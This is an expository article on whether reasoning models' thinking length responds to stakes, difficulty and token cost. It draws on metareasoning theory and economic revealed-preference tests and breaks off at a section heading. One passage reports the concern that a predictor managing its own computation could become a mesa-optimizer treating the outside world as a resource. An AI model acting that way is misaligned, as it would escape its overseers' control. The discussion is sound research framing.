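# Testing whether a model's thinking effort tracks stakes, difficulty and cost

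## What it means for a model to decide how long to think

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. The tokens in that reasoning are its thinking tokens, and counting them is the usual way to measure its thinking effort, which is how much computation it uses before answering. OpenAI popularised reasoning models in 2024 with o1, and about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with a public account of how it had trained the model. Reasoning models are now a standard part of new releases, as Raschka writes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*.

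OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, uses "reasoning tokens" for the same thing. Some researchers use "thinking tokens" much more narrowly. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), the term covers only words such as "wait" and "but", and the average response in that study contained 106 of them. The broad sense is more useful for measuring effort, because every reasoning token uses computation, whatever the word.

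### How the thinking ends

At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one. One of these tokens is a special marker that ends the thinking and starts the answer. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) explain in *Settle* that this marker competes with all the other tokens to be drawn. An operator can also impose a hard cap on length, but short of the cap, the model's output determines when thinking stops. If the marker had a 1-in-1,000 chance at every step, thinking would last 1,000 tokens on average. In practice the chance depends on the problem and on everything the model has written so far, so some problems get more thinking than others.

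The chance that a model produces the closing marker often stays low well after it has an answer. Brown and colleagues cut reasoning traces at many points and prompted the model for a short answer at each. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, 87.8% of traces reached a correct answer early and kept it at every later cut. In half of those traces, the model had settled on the answer by about 21% of the way through. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025), the closing marker was often among the ten most likely tokens at the end of a sentence, but "wait", "or" or "but" tended to rank higher.

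In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) conclude that it does. They replaced ordinary sampling with a search that keeps the reasoning paths to which the model gives the highest average probability. On 100 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 84% to 92% while thinking fell from 3,126 tokens to about 2,200. "Know" overstates the result, which shows that the model's probabilities over whole paths hold information about good stopping points and that sampling one token at a time uses this information poorly.

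Tokens after the first correct answer are not always wasted, because a model may still have grounds for doubting that answer. In one trace that Brown and colleagues reproduce, the model reached the right angle for a pie chart, 107 degrees, then changed it to 106, and later came back to 107.

### Imitation and reinforcement

The probability that a model ends its thinking comes from training, which usually has two stages. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the model first learns to imitate written-out reasoning and is then reinforced for correct answers.

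In imitation, the model receives a finished trace and training makes each of its tokens more probable. Brown and colleagues split the penalty for a token *z* that continues the reasoning into two parts:

$$-\log \pi(z) = -\log(1-p) - \log q(z)$$

Here *π(z)* is the probability that the model gives to *z*, *p* is the probability of closing at that point, and *q(z)* is the probability of *z* given that the thinking goes on. The first part teaches the model to continue, and the second teaches it what to write next. Where the trace ends, the penalty becomes −log *p*, and the model learns to stop there. A model trained this way therefore learns the length habits of whoever wrote the traces. The writer is often a stronger model, whose traces are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary outputs, according to *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025). Conversely, *Self-Distillation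 Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reasoning model on short answers suppresses its long reasoning. If the teacher thought longer about hard problems, the student will copy that, but imitation never tests whether the length was worth it.

Reinforcement trains a model on its own attempts. A checker scores the final answers, and training raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts and lowers it in failed ones. The cleanest case is DeepSeek-R1's sibling, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained without any imitation (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags, and training compared its total with the group's average. During this training, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from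 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew steadily longer, though nobody had shown the model how long to think. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) stresses that the checker scores only the solution, not the thinking. The reward also didn't penalize using more tokens. The only limit on length was a cap of 32,768 tokens per response, and when DeepSeek doubled it late in training, length and accuracy both jumped.

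This growth may come partly from the model learning that thinking helps, but the way the training algorithm calculates its loss also matters. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, divides each response's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer is penalized less per token when it is long. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) attributes some of the growth to this bias. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which one model went through reinforcement learning twice, with only the loss function changed. The model's responses got longer under GRPO and shorter under a rival algorithm, GSPO. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), two other models wrote shorter responses as their reinforcement learning went on. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not determine whether a model's thinking gets longer or shorter.

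### The value of computation

An older literature on metareasoning, which is reasoning about how to reason, offers an account of when to stop thinking that neither kind of training provides. It began with Ronald Howard, who asked in 1966 how much one should pay for a piece of information. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), in 1968 James Matheson applied the idea to computations, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) opens with the example of a chess player who has a promising move and a running clock, and must choose between playing the move, examining it further and looking at something else. The standard formulation comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

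Their agent has a belief state *b*, which fixes how good it expects each available action *a* to be. It can act at once, or it can first perform a computation *c*. The computation changes nothing in the outside world. It moves the agent to a new belief state *b′*, and it costs something, usually time or energy. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the outcome from that step of thinking, minus the cost of the step. In the notation of De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, lightly rearranged:

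$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a') \mid b']\right] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b] - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

*U* is utility, a measure of how good the result is. The first term is the expected utility of the best action after the computation, averaged over the computation's possible outcomes. The second is the expected utility of the best action now. The agent should perform the computation with the highest value, and stop and act when no computation has a positive value.

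Suppose a customer has a builder's bill for £460. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the builder added it up correctly and a 10% chance that it overcharges her by £20. She can pay or dispute it, and disputing a correct bill would cost her £5 in time and goodwill. Her expected loss is £2 if she pays at once (10% of £20) and £4.50 if she disputes at once (90% of £5), so without further thought she should pay. Checking the sum would show her whether the bill is right and take a minute, which she values at 50p. She would then pay a correct bill or dispute a wrong one, and lose nothing more either way. The check removes the £2 expected loss and costs 50p, so its value is £1.50 and she should do it. A second check would have a value of minus 50p, because it would cost the same and tell her nothing new.

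Checking the bill has value only because it might change what she does. If she had no way of disputing the bill, checking it would simply cost her 50p, however likely a mistake was. The right amount of checking can change with the size of the possible overcharge or the price of a minute, and the testable predictions come from this relationship.

The formula looks only one step ahead, which can mislead when one step cannot change a decision but several could. Russell and Wefald's full definition, as Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) restate it in *Learning to select computations*, counts the improvement from performing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. In their example, a tornado is approaching and a single simulation may never make an emergency manager confident enough not to evacuate a city, while two might. Hay and colleagues proved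 that whenever the one-step rule favours continuing, the best possible rule does too. The reverse is not always true, so the one-step rule tends to stop too early. A single token of reasoning hardly ever changes a language model's answer, so if tokens were valued one at a time, nearly all of them would seem not worth generating and the model would never start thinking. It makes more sense to value longer stretches of thinking.

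De Sabbata and colleagues apply the theory directly to language models, treating reasoning tokens as computations and possible answers as actions. They reward a chain of reasoning for how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a fixed penalty per token. This reward can be used for training, but calculating it requires the correct answer, so a model facing a new question must rely on whatever rule it learned in training.

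### A heuristic, a sensitivity and a calculation

Calculating exactly how long to think is impractical, because choosing computations optimally is generally harder than solving the original problem. Sezener notes that a perfect metareasoner would often do worse than a system that did no metareasoning. Horvitz and Breese explain in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that resources used to decide how to think are no longer available for the problem itself. Any practical system therefore needs a shortcut, and a shortcut can perform well. Callaway and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of a few easily computed quantities to a task in which each further observation carried a penalty, and it scored at most about 5% below the optimal policy.

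Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for users of its Claude models, describes the model as determining "whether to think and how much", which could mean at least three things.

A difficulty-correlated heuristic is a learned rule that sets effort from signs of difficulty, without regard to stakes or cost. These signs might include a long problem statement or the phrasing of an olympiad question. Similarly, a customer might check long bills and skip short ones, no matter how large the amounts are or how busy she is.

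Cost-benefit sensitivity is a property of behaviour. A model has it if its effort responds in the right direction to stakes, cost and expected gain when each varies alone, even when they are presented in ways unlike those in its training. A customer with the same sensitivity checks more carefully when more money is at risk and less carefully when she is in a hurry, and she may do this entirely by feel.

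The claim that a model explicitly calculates how long to think is a claim about its internal mechanism. If it is true, the network represents the expected gain from more thinking and the cost of that thinking, and a comparison between the two drives the probability that the model stops thinking.

A model with a large enough set of learned rules could respond to stakes and cost as well as difficulty without making any comparison. A model that does make the comparison could also use such poor estimates that its behaviour looks insensitive to them. How far behaviour can support conclusions about internal structure is a separate problem.

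DeepSeek-R1 shows why it is worth distinguishing a heuristic of thinking longer on harder tasks from cost-benefit sensitivity. DeepSeek-AI reports that the model spends fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, though it still overthinks some easy questions. Cost-benefit sensitivity would often produce this pattern, but none of the rewards the company describes penalizes the model for using more tokens.

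### Why the mechanism matters

How a model decides how long to think matters in practice because a model that ignores stakes will think too little about some important questions and too much about trivial ones. More fundamentally, it bears on the model's goals. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examine the hope that a system trained only to predict text would be safer than one that pursues ends of its own. But they note that no predictor can model the whole world in detail, so a competent one has to choose how to use its limited capacity. They think this probably requires some machinery for planning and optimisation, directed at the system's own time and attention. That would make the predictor in some capacity a "mesa-optimizer", their term for a trained system that itself searches for options that do well by some objective. They call the problem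 "far from fatal", but worry that such a system might misjudge which resources are its own and start treating the outside world as another resource for making better predictions. They add that it looks very difficult to tell from behaviour whether a system is managing only its own resources or also trying to use the outside world.

People disagree about whether a system that chooses among its own computations thereby has a goal. Some say it does, though only a small one, because it selects means by how well they serve an end. Others say the selection is just part of how the system makes predictions. A chess program, for example, can skip unpromising lines without having any goal beyond the game. Hubinger and colleagues rely on a related idea, that a pure predictor is "myopic", meaning that it makes each output the best prediction at that point and never changes an early output to make later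 ones easier to predict.

Thinking tokens challenge the view that a model pursues nothing, since by Russell and Wefald's account their whole value lies in the answer that comes later. A model trained by imitation can write "wait" just because its teacher would have, without aiming at the answer, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens early tokens for what they lead to. If a heuristic that correlates with difficulty explains how long reasoning models think, then thinking length is not evidence of goal-directed choice. The view that a model pursues nothing becomes harder to hold if effort also follows stakes and cost when they are presented in unfamiliar forms.

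## What the cost-benefit account predicts

The customer with the builder's bill had one check to consider. A reasoning model can go on thinking for thousands of tokens, and the chance that its answer is right changes as it does so. Let *p(n)* be the probability of a correct answer after *n* thinking tokens. This function is the gain curve. Let *S* be the stakes, meaning how much better a right answer is than a wrong one, and let *c* be the cost of each token. A system that weighs benefits against costs would choose the *n* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

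$$S\,p(n) - c\,n$$

The formula treats the length of the thinking as fixed in advance. In practice the length depends on what the model finds as it thinks, but the formula still works if *n* is the average length under a stopping rule and *p* is the accuracy the rule achieves.

### Predictions that hold for any gain curve

Researchers can only estimate a model's gain curve, so the most useful predictions are those that hold whatever its shape. Suppose the best length is *n*₁ when the stakes are *S*₁ and *n*₂ when they are higher, at *S*₂, while the cost per token stays the same. Because *n*₁ is best at the lower stakes, it does at least as well there as *n*₂ would. Because *n*₂ is best at the higher stakes, it does at least as well there as *n*₁ would:

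$$S_1 p(n_1) - c\,n_1 \;\ge\; S_1 p(n_2) - c\,n_2$$

$$S_2 p(n_2) - c\,n_2 \;\ge\; S_2 p(n_1) - c\,n_1$$

Adding the two inequalities makes the costs cancel, since each length appears once on either side. What remains is:

$$(S_2 - S_1)\,\bigl(p(n_2) - p(n_1)\bigr) \;\ge\; 0$$

Because *S*₂ is larger than *S*₁, *p(n*₂*)* must be at least as large as *p(n*₁*)*, so accuracy cannot fall when the stakes rise. Effort cannot fall either, as long as tokens cost something. This is because the first inequality implies that the extra tokens cost at least as much as the extra accuracy was worth at the lower stakes. If *n*₂ were shorter than *n*₁ and no less accurate, it would have been the better choice at the lower stakes too.

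The same method works for cost. Now let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the best lengths at a lower cost *c*₁ and a higher cost *c*₂, with the stakes unchanged. Writing out the two inequalities and adding them makes the accuracy terms cancel:

$$(c_2 - c_1)\,(n_1 - n_2) \;\ge\; 0$$

So effort cannot rise when tokens become more expensive.

Both proofs hold even if the curve jumps, levels off or turns down. It would turn down if a model reasoned its way out of a correct answer, which *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) shows can happen. The proofs do assume that the curve stays the same when the stakes or the cost change. If an experimenter raises the stakes by adding an alarming sentence to the prompt, and that sentence makes the model reason worse, accuracy can fall even if the model still weighs costs and benefits.

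The cost-benefit account predicts that effort won't fall as stakes rise, but effort may stay the same. For example, a problem might need a calculation of exactly 3,000 tokens, where finishing it raises accuracy by 60 percentage points and doing only part of it doesn't help. At 0.00001 dollars per token, the calculation costs 3 cents, so it is worth doing whenever the stakes exceed 5 cents. Raising the stakes from 1 dollar to 100 dollars should then have no effect on effort. A flat response on one problem is therefore poor evidence against the account. But in a large set of problems where accuracy depends on thinking in different ways, some should be close to the point where more thinking becomes worthwhile, so average effort should rise with the stakes.

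### How large the response should be

Predicting the size of the response requires a particular curve. A convenient one rises quickly and then approaches a ceiling exponentially:

$$p(n) = p_0 + D\,\bigl(1 - e^{-n/T}\bigr)$$

Here *p*₀ is the accuracy without any thinking, and *D* is the total amount that thinking could ever add. *T* is a time scale in tokens. After *T* tokens the model has about 63% of the possible gain, and after 3*T* it has 95%. Thinking should continue until the next token adds no more than it costs, which gives:

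$$\frac{SD}{T}\,e^{-n/T} = c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n^* = T \ln\frac{SD}{cT}$$

If *SD* is no larger than *cT*, the cost of the first token exceeds its benefit, and the best length is zero. The one-step rule does not stop too early here because each token adds less than the one before. Callaway and colleagues call the rule optimal under that condition.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 dollar and each token costs 0.00001 dollars (10 dollars per million). Thinking can add up to 60 percentage points of accuracy (*D* = 0.6), and the time scale is 2,000 tokens. The first token then adds 0.03 cents of expected value, which is 30 times its cost. The benefit of each additional token halves about every 1,390 tokens and equals the cost of a token after 2,000 × ln 30, or about 6,800 tokens. By then the model has used 6.8 cents' worth of tokens and gained 58 of the possible 60 points.

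Doubling the stakes doubles the benefit of every token. That benefit halves about every 1,390 tokens, so it takes about 1,390 more tokens to fall to the cost, which makes the best length about a fifth longer. Halving the cost per token has the same effect. The best length grows much more slowly than the stakes. If the answer were worth 100 dollars instead of 1, the best length would be about 16,000 tokens, only 2.4 times as long.

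Accuracy would change even less. Doubling the stakes raises the gain from 58 points to 59. An experiment that recorded only whether the answers were right would need a very large sample to detect that difference, while the extra tokens could be fairly easy to detect.

The best length depends only on the ratio of stakes to cost, because multiplying *S* and *c* by the same number multiplies *Sp(n) − cn* by that number and leaves the same *n* best. If a prompt makes a correct answer worth 10 dollars instead of 1 and also makes each token ten times as expensive, effort should stay the same. A model that had learned to think longer whenever a prompt mentions a large sum would fail this test, though it would pass a test that raised only the stakes. A fixed payment that the model receives whether its answer is right or wrong shouldn't affect effort either, because *S* is the difference between the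 two outcomes.

Raising payoffs without raising the cost of effort should make people think longer too. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020), in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, tested this on more than 1,600 people recruited online. Each played one of two strategy games once, for a chance at either a high or a low bonus. Many standard models of play predict no change when all payoffs grow in proportion, while models of costly reasoning predict one. Raising players' own bonus made them take over 40% longer in both games and choose clearly bad moves less often. In the more complex game, however, it did not make the most sophisticated move more common, because the gain from more thinking had levelled off for these players.

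### Why effort should rise and then fall with difficulty

In the example, a harder problem can have a larger *T*, because it needs more work, or a smaller *D*, because thinking can add less. With the stakes at 1 dollar and the other numbers unchanged, increasing *T* gives the following results.

| Time scale *T* (tokens) | Best length (tokens) | Accuracy gained (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 2,400 | 59.5 |
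| 2,000 | 6,800 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 17,900 | 50 |
| 22,000 | 22,100 | 38 |
| 40,000 | 16,200 | 20 |
| 50,000 | 9,100 | 10 |
| 60,000 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy falls steadily as the work increases, but effort peaks near *T* = 22,000 and then drops, reaching zero at 60,000. When progress is slower, the model needs more tokens, but each token is worth less. The need for more tokens raises effort until the peak, after which their lower value outweighs it. From 60,000 onwards, the best policy is to answer at once and accept a probable mistake. So a model that writes very little about a very hard problem, as some models do on hard puzzles, may be behaving sensibly.

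*D* has a simpler effect, since lowering it can shorten the best length but never lengthen it. At *T* = 2,000, thinking isn't worthwhile if the possible gain is 2 percentage points or less. This applies both to a question the model gets right 99% of the time without thinking and to one it will get wrong however long it thinks. So the failure rate alone doesn't determine how much thinking a problem deserves. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) makes the same point about people and models, arguing that similar difficulty can justify either continuing or stopping, depending on what further work is likely to achieve.

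The rise and fall does not depend on the exponential curve. Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, derives it from a classic model of decision-making in which a person chooses between two options as noisy evidence builds up, and each moment of waiting has a cost. More complex problems have noisier evidence, so they would take longer if the person always waited for the same amount of evidence. But a person who chooses the best amount for each problem settles for less as the noise increases, because reaching the same certainty would take too long. As complexity increases, decision time first rises and then falls, while accuracy declines throughout. Gonçalves extends the result to a broad class of models in which information is costly, assuming that time spent is proportional to total cost.

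For reasoning models, the fixed threshold is the bigger problem. A system that thinks until it reaches a set level of confidence will spend longer on harder problems without considering whether the extra thinking is worth it. Effort that rises with difficulty is therefore weak evidence that a model weighs costs and benefits. A drop in effort on the hardest problems would be stronger evidence, though a learned habit of giving up on certain kinds of question could also produce it.

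The absence of a fall is also hard to interpret, because a model may not recognise at the start that a problem is very hard. In the 2026 version of the paper, Gonçalves explicitly assumes that the decision-maker observes the complexity beforehand and adjusts to it. A decision experiment with easy and hard trials and limited time shows why this matters. For one version, *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) calculates that the best evidence threshold for hard trials is zero, so a participant should guess immediately. In another version, a single threshold had to cover both types of trial. The best threshold then decreased over time, because a trial that is still undecided after a long wait is probably hard, and it makes sense to settle for less evidence. A reasoning model in the same position might reasonably spend thousands of tokens before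 giving up.

Differences in ability complicate comparisons between models. Gonçalves finds that more able decision-makers are faster on simple problems and slower on complex ones, and the exponential example shows why. Suppose a stronger model needs half as many tokens as a weaker one to make the same progress. If a problem's time scale is 60,000 for the weaker model, it is 30,000 for the stronger one. The weaker model should then give up at once, while the stronger one should think for about 20,800 tokens. Averaging the two models' token counts would blur the peak that each should show separately.

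The stakes should also matter most on very hard problems. Doubling the stakes adds about 0.69*T* tokens to the best length for any problem already worth thinking about, so the increase grows with the time scale *T*. It can also make a problem worth attempting when it wasn't before. At *T* = 80,000, the best length is zero when the answer is worth 1 dollar and about 32,400 tokens when it is worth 2 dollars.

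### What economists require

Economists have a similar problem with people, because they can observe people's choices but not their costs of thinking. They can use a revealed-preference test to check whether any costs at all could explain a pattern of choices. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) develops such a test for mistakes. It shows when errors could result from a sensible decision not to gather more information, without assuming anything about what information costs.

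Their test has two conditions. The first is that people could not do better, given what they have learned, by consistently switching from one action to another. A model fails this condition if its "yes" answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are right only 40% of the time and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, because it would do better to answer "no" in all those cases. The second is that reassigning the attention given to one decision problem to another should not raise the total payoff across all the problems.

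Suppose a model answers a set of questions with 70% accuracy when each is worth 1 dollar, and the same set with 65% accuracy when each is worth 10 dollars. Its combined expected payoff from one question at each value is 0.70 + 6.50 = 7.20 dollars. Swapping its two ways of thinking would raise the payoff to 0.65 + 7.00 = 7.65 dollars without changing the total amount of thinking, so the model has misallocated its effort whatever thinking costs. The condition generalizes the proof about stakes, and the costs cancel for the same reason.

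The conclusion holds only if the questions and the model's initial beliefs about them are the same at both prices, and a given way of thinking costs the same whatever the answer is worth. The experimenter also needs to know the right answers and have enough attempts to estimate accuracy at each price. But the test doesn't require token counts, so it would still work if the visible reasoning were a poor measure of how much the model computes.

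Passing the test is much less informative than failing it. A model that ignores the stakes passes, because its accuracy is the same at 1 dollar and at 10 and swapping the thinking it does at each would gain nothing. Its behaviour is consistent with a cost of thinking that is negligible up to some length and prohibitive beyond it. To show that effort responds to the stakes, an experiment has to find that accuracy rises with them on problems where more thinking helps.

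Alaoui and Penta (2018), in *Cost-benefit analysis in reasoning*, start further back and ask what must be true of a person's decision to stop thinking for cost-benefit language to describe it at all. They consider the conditions "weak and intuitive". A later extension, by Alaoui and Penta (2021), covers people who plan two steps of reasoning ahead, and restates the conditions:

- **Scope.** If every action leads to the same payoff, the person has no reason to think further. Adding a bonus that does not depend on the action leaves the decision to think unchanged.
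- **Cost-independence.** The payment that would just persuade someone to take another, pointless step of reasoning is the same whatever the payoffs are. Thinking therefore has a cost of its own, separate from the stakes.
- **Continuity.** If some payment would persuade the person to think further, then there is an exact amount at which they would be indifferent.
- **Consequentialism.** The person values stopping now according to the action they would take now.

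Under further conditions, the value of thinking equals the value of the information it is expected to produce. One condition is that the person expects to use any new understanding well, so that no simple swap of one action for another would improve on the choice they would make after thinking.

The scope condition predicts that a language model should not think at all if a prompt makes every answer worth the same, because *S* is then zero. Cost-independence is easier to violate than it looks. Alaoui and Penta list choking under pressure, where high stakes themselves make people perform worse, among the behaviours that the cost-benefit approach doesn't seem to fit. A prompt about mortal danger could conceivably do the same to a model. A drop in accuracy at high stakes would then show only that the prompt had affected how well the model could think.

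### Whose payoff counts

All of these tests need a value for *S*, and for a language model there are at least three candidates. One is the reward the developer gave for correct answers during training. Another is any payoff stated in the prompt. A third is any real consequences of the answer, which can be serious even when the prompt doesn't include them, as with a casual question about a drug dose.

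These can differ widely. Suppose training gave one point for each correct answer and took away a small amount *λ* for each token. In the exponential example, the length that earns the most reward is:

$$n^* = T \ln\frac{D}{\lambda T}$$

The formula does not include money offered in the prompt. If a prompt offers a million dollars for a correct answer, the reward is still one point, so the best length is the same as for a quiz question. A model that ignores the offer may therefore be maximising its training reward. It would still lack cost-benefit sensitivity towards the stated stakes, but because of what training rewarded rather than a failure to balance gains against costs.

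In the rewards published for DeepSeek-R1, *λ* is zero, so the reward favours more thinking, up to the length limit, as long as the gain curve is still rising. Once the curve levels off, the reward is the same wherever the model stops, and the model's habits determine the stopping point.

Training can also reward length itself, even by accident. Wang points out that if a model has learned to favour features of longer responses for their own sake, continuing can remain valuable under the learned objective even when it barely improves accuracy any more. In the formula, a bonus of *b* for every token reduces the effective cost to *c − b*. If the bonus is larger than the cost, the model should never stop before it reaches the limit. The cost is also ambiguous, because a user may pay for each token, the company running the model pays for the hardware, and a prompt can state a third price that nobody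 is actually charged.

Almost any length of thinking is optimal for some choice of payoff and cost, so the claim that a model weighs costs and benefits is testable only if researchers specify the payoff before the experiment. They can also check whether a stated payoff affects anything the model does. For example, they could let it answer "I don't know" and vary the stated penalty for a wrong answer. If a larger penalty makes the model decline more often but not think any longer, the stated payoff influences its answers but not its effort. If nothing changes, the model may be following a payoff that the prompt does not control.

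## Measuring thinking effort and what it buys

Testing these predictions requires measuring how much a model thinks and how much accuracy it gains by thinking. Within a single model, the number of thinking tokens is a good measure of computation, because each token takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic, about two operations per parameter according to *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025).

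Token counts are less reliable for comparisons between models, because a model with more active parameters does more arithmetic per token and because models split text into tokens differently. The effect of splitting text differently may be small in practice. In *LiveK12Bench* (2026), token counts for identical questions differed by less than 9% between models, while response lengths differed about fivefold. Token counts are also not the same as time, energy or price, as *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. An experiment that includes instructions to hurry should therefore record seconds as well as tokens.

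Many companies hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, so counting the visible text would badly underestimate the models' effort. The companies usually report how many tokens a model generated, including the hidden ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses these reported counts because no other measure was available for every model, but warns that companies don't all count tokens the same way. A bigger limitation is that outsiders cannot cut a hidden trace short to see what the model would have answered, so most evidence about how much thinking helps comes from open models.

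### Logarithms and repeated runs

*Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025) found that a large Qwen3 model used 1,000 to 2,000 thinking tokens on most medical questions, but over 10,000 on some. A few traces that long can dominate an average. If nine traces have 1,500 tokens and one has 12,000, the mean is 2,550. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 1,850, which is closer to a typical trace. On a log scale, a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens also counts the same as one from 5,000 to 10,000, so easy and hard problems can count equally. The ordinary mean is still the right one for calculating a bill.

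Because sampling is random, the same model can write traces of very different lengths for the same problem. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) averages three runs per item before taking logarithms, and other studies use 25 or 50. The number needed depends on the size of the expected effect. In the earlier example, doubling the stakes made the best length about a fifth longer, which is 0.19 on a natural-log scale. Suppose that repeated runs of one problem have a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale. With five runs at each level of stakes, the standard error of the difference is 0.32, which is too large to detect the effect reliably. Repeating this on 100 problems reduces the standard error to 0.03, which makes the effect easy to detect.

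Measuring accuracy also requires repeated runs. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, compared two effort settings of GPT-5.6 Terra. The high setting used 12% more tokens and changed the average score by −1.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to +0.7. Scores on individual tasks differed no more between the two settings than between identical runs.

### Equal counts and unequal work

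Two reasoning traces of the same length may contain different amounts of useful thinking. A language model computes each token through a stack of layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) worked out what the model would have predicted after each layer and called a token "deep-thinking" if the prediction settled only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. Across eight model variants and four sets of hard questions, accuracy had an average correlation of 0.69 with the share of deep-thinking tokens and −0.59 with the total token count.

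These correlations look stronger than they would for individual responses, because Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the group averages. A deep-thinking token takes no more arithmetic than any other, since every token passes through all the layers. The measure may therefore reflect the quality of the thinking more than its amount. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, used the gap between the full model's prediction and that of a small, shallow predictor. The gap was larger on harder problems, but more accurate reasoning had smaller gaps. So one measure of work per token rises with accuracy and the other falls, and neither is an obvious replacement for counting tokens.

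Length can also distort measurements of a model's internal states. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tracked these states while models worked on 1,500 problems. The path through the states looked less direct on harder problems, but longer paths are less direct anyway. After the researchers used a regression to remove the effect of log length, the paths were more direct on harder problems. The way a model computes can therefore change along with its token count, and higher stakes might conceivably change the computation without changing the count. Caplin and Dean's test would be a useful check on this because it uses accuracy instead of token counts.

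### Estimating the gain curve

To estimate a gain curve, a researcher cuts finished traces at set points, as Brown and colleagues did, and gives each shortened trace back to the model with text that ends the thinking and forces an answer. The curve shows the share of correct answers at each cut, over many problems.

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut the trace at every tenth of its length, with three runs per question. They used two multiple-choice tests, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions on many subjects). The model could generate only one token after each cut, so it could not keep reasoning in its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no thinking and with the full trace.

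| Model | GPQA Diamond, none | GPQA Diamond, full | MMLU-Pro, none | MMLU-Pro, full |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8 | 54.4 | 40.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | 49.0 | 43.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.4 | 62.5 | 50.4 | 76.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.6 | 65.7 | 42.5 | 74.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.3 | 73.1 | 46.4 | 79.4 |

The gains came mostly from the content of the reasoning. Replacing the trace with the same number of random tokens changed accuracy by between −3.9 and +4.2 points compared with no thinking. A trace from another question did no better and sometimes reduced accuracy, by up to 18 points. The question's own trace with its tokens shuffled still raised accuracy by up to 11 points.

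Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace, whereas in the exponential example the first tokens help the most. Measuring progress as a fraction of the trace may explain part of this difference. A tenth of a trace can be 100 tokens on one question and 1,000 on another, and if models often stop soon after working out an answer, those moments will fall near the end of the scale however long the trace is. To apply the formula *Sp(n) − cn*, a researcher needs accuracy as a function of the number of tokens, which can be measured by cutting traces at fixed counts, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and keeping the final answer of any trace that has already ended.

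The shape of the curve also depends on the task. *Think or Not?* (2025) tracks one model's uncertainty about the answer after each paragraph of reasoning. Uncertainty fell almost at once on commonsense questions and gradually on MMLU-Pro, but on a true-or-false logic test it rose before it fell. A curve measured on one set of problems is therefore a poor guide to the curve on another.

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest opening part of each trace from which the model could already give the right answer. For four models on two mathematics tests, 61% to 93% of the steps came after this point. These figures overstate how much thinking a model could save, because the study used only traces that ended correctly, and a model would have to know that its first correct answer was correct in order to stop there. The shortest opening they tried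 was one step, so they couldn't distinguish problems that needed no thinking from those that needed one step. The result also depends on which model reads the trace. For Qwen3-30B on grade-school problems, the share of unneeded steps fell from 91% to 34% when GPT-4o-mini read the traces instead.

Cutting traces only tests the effect of thinking less than the model usually does. To test the effect of thinking more, researchers can add "Wait" at the model's usual stopping point, but the result depends on how they extend the thinking. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that repeatedly adding "Wait" could lower accuracy, while shifting the model's internal activations towards slower thinking raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points on average.

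Comparing traces of different natural lengths also gives a misleading gain curve. In the study by Ballon and colleagues, shorter traces were more accurate for every model, even though accuracy generally rose as a trace went on. This is probably because models write more when they are struggling.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

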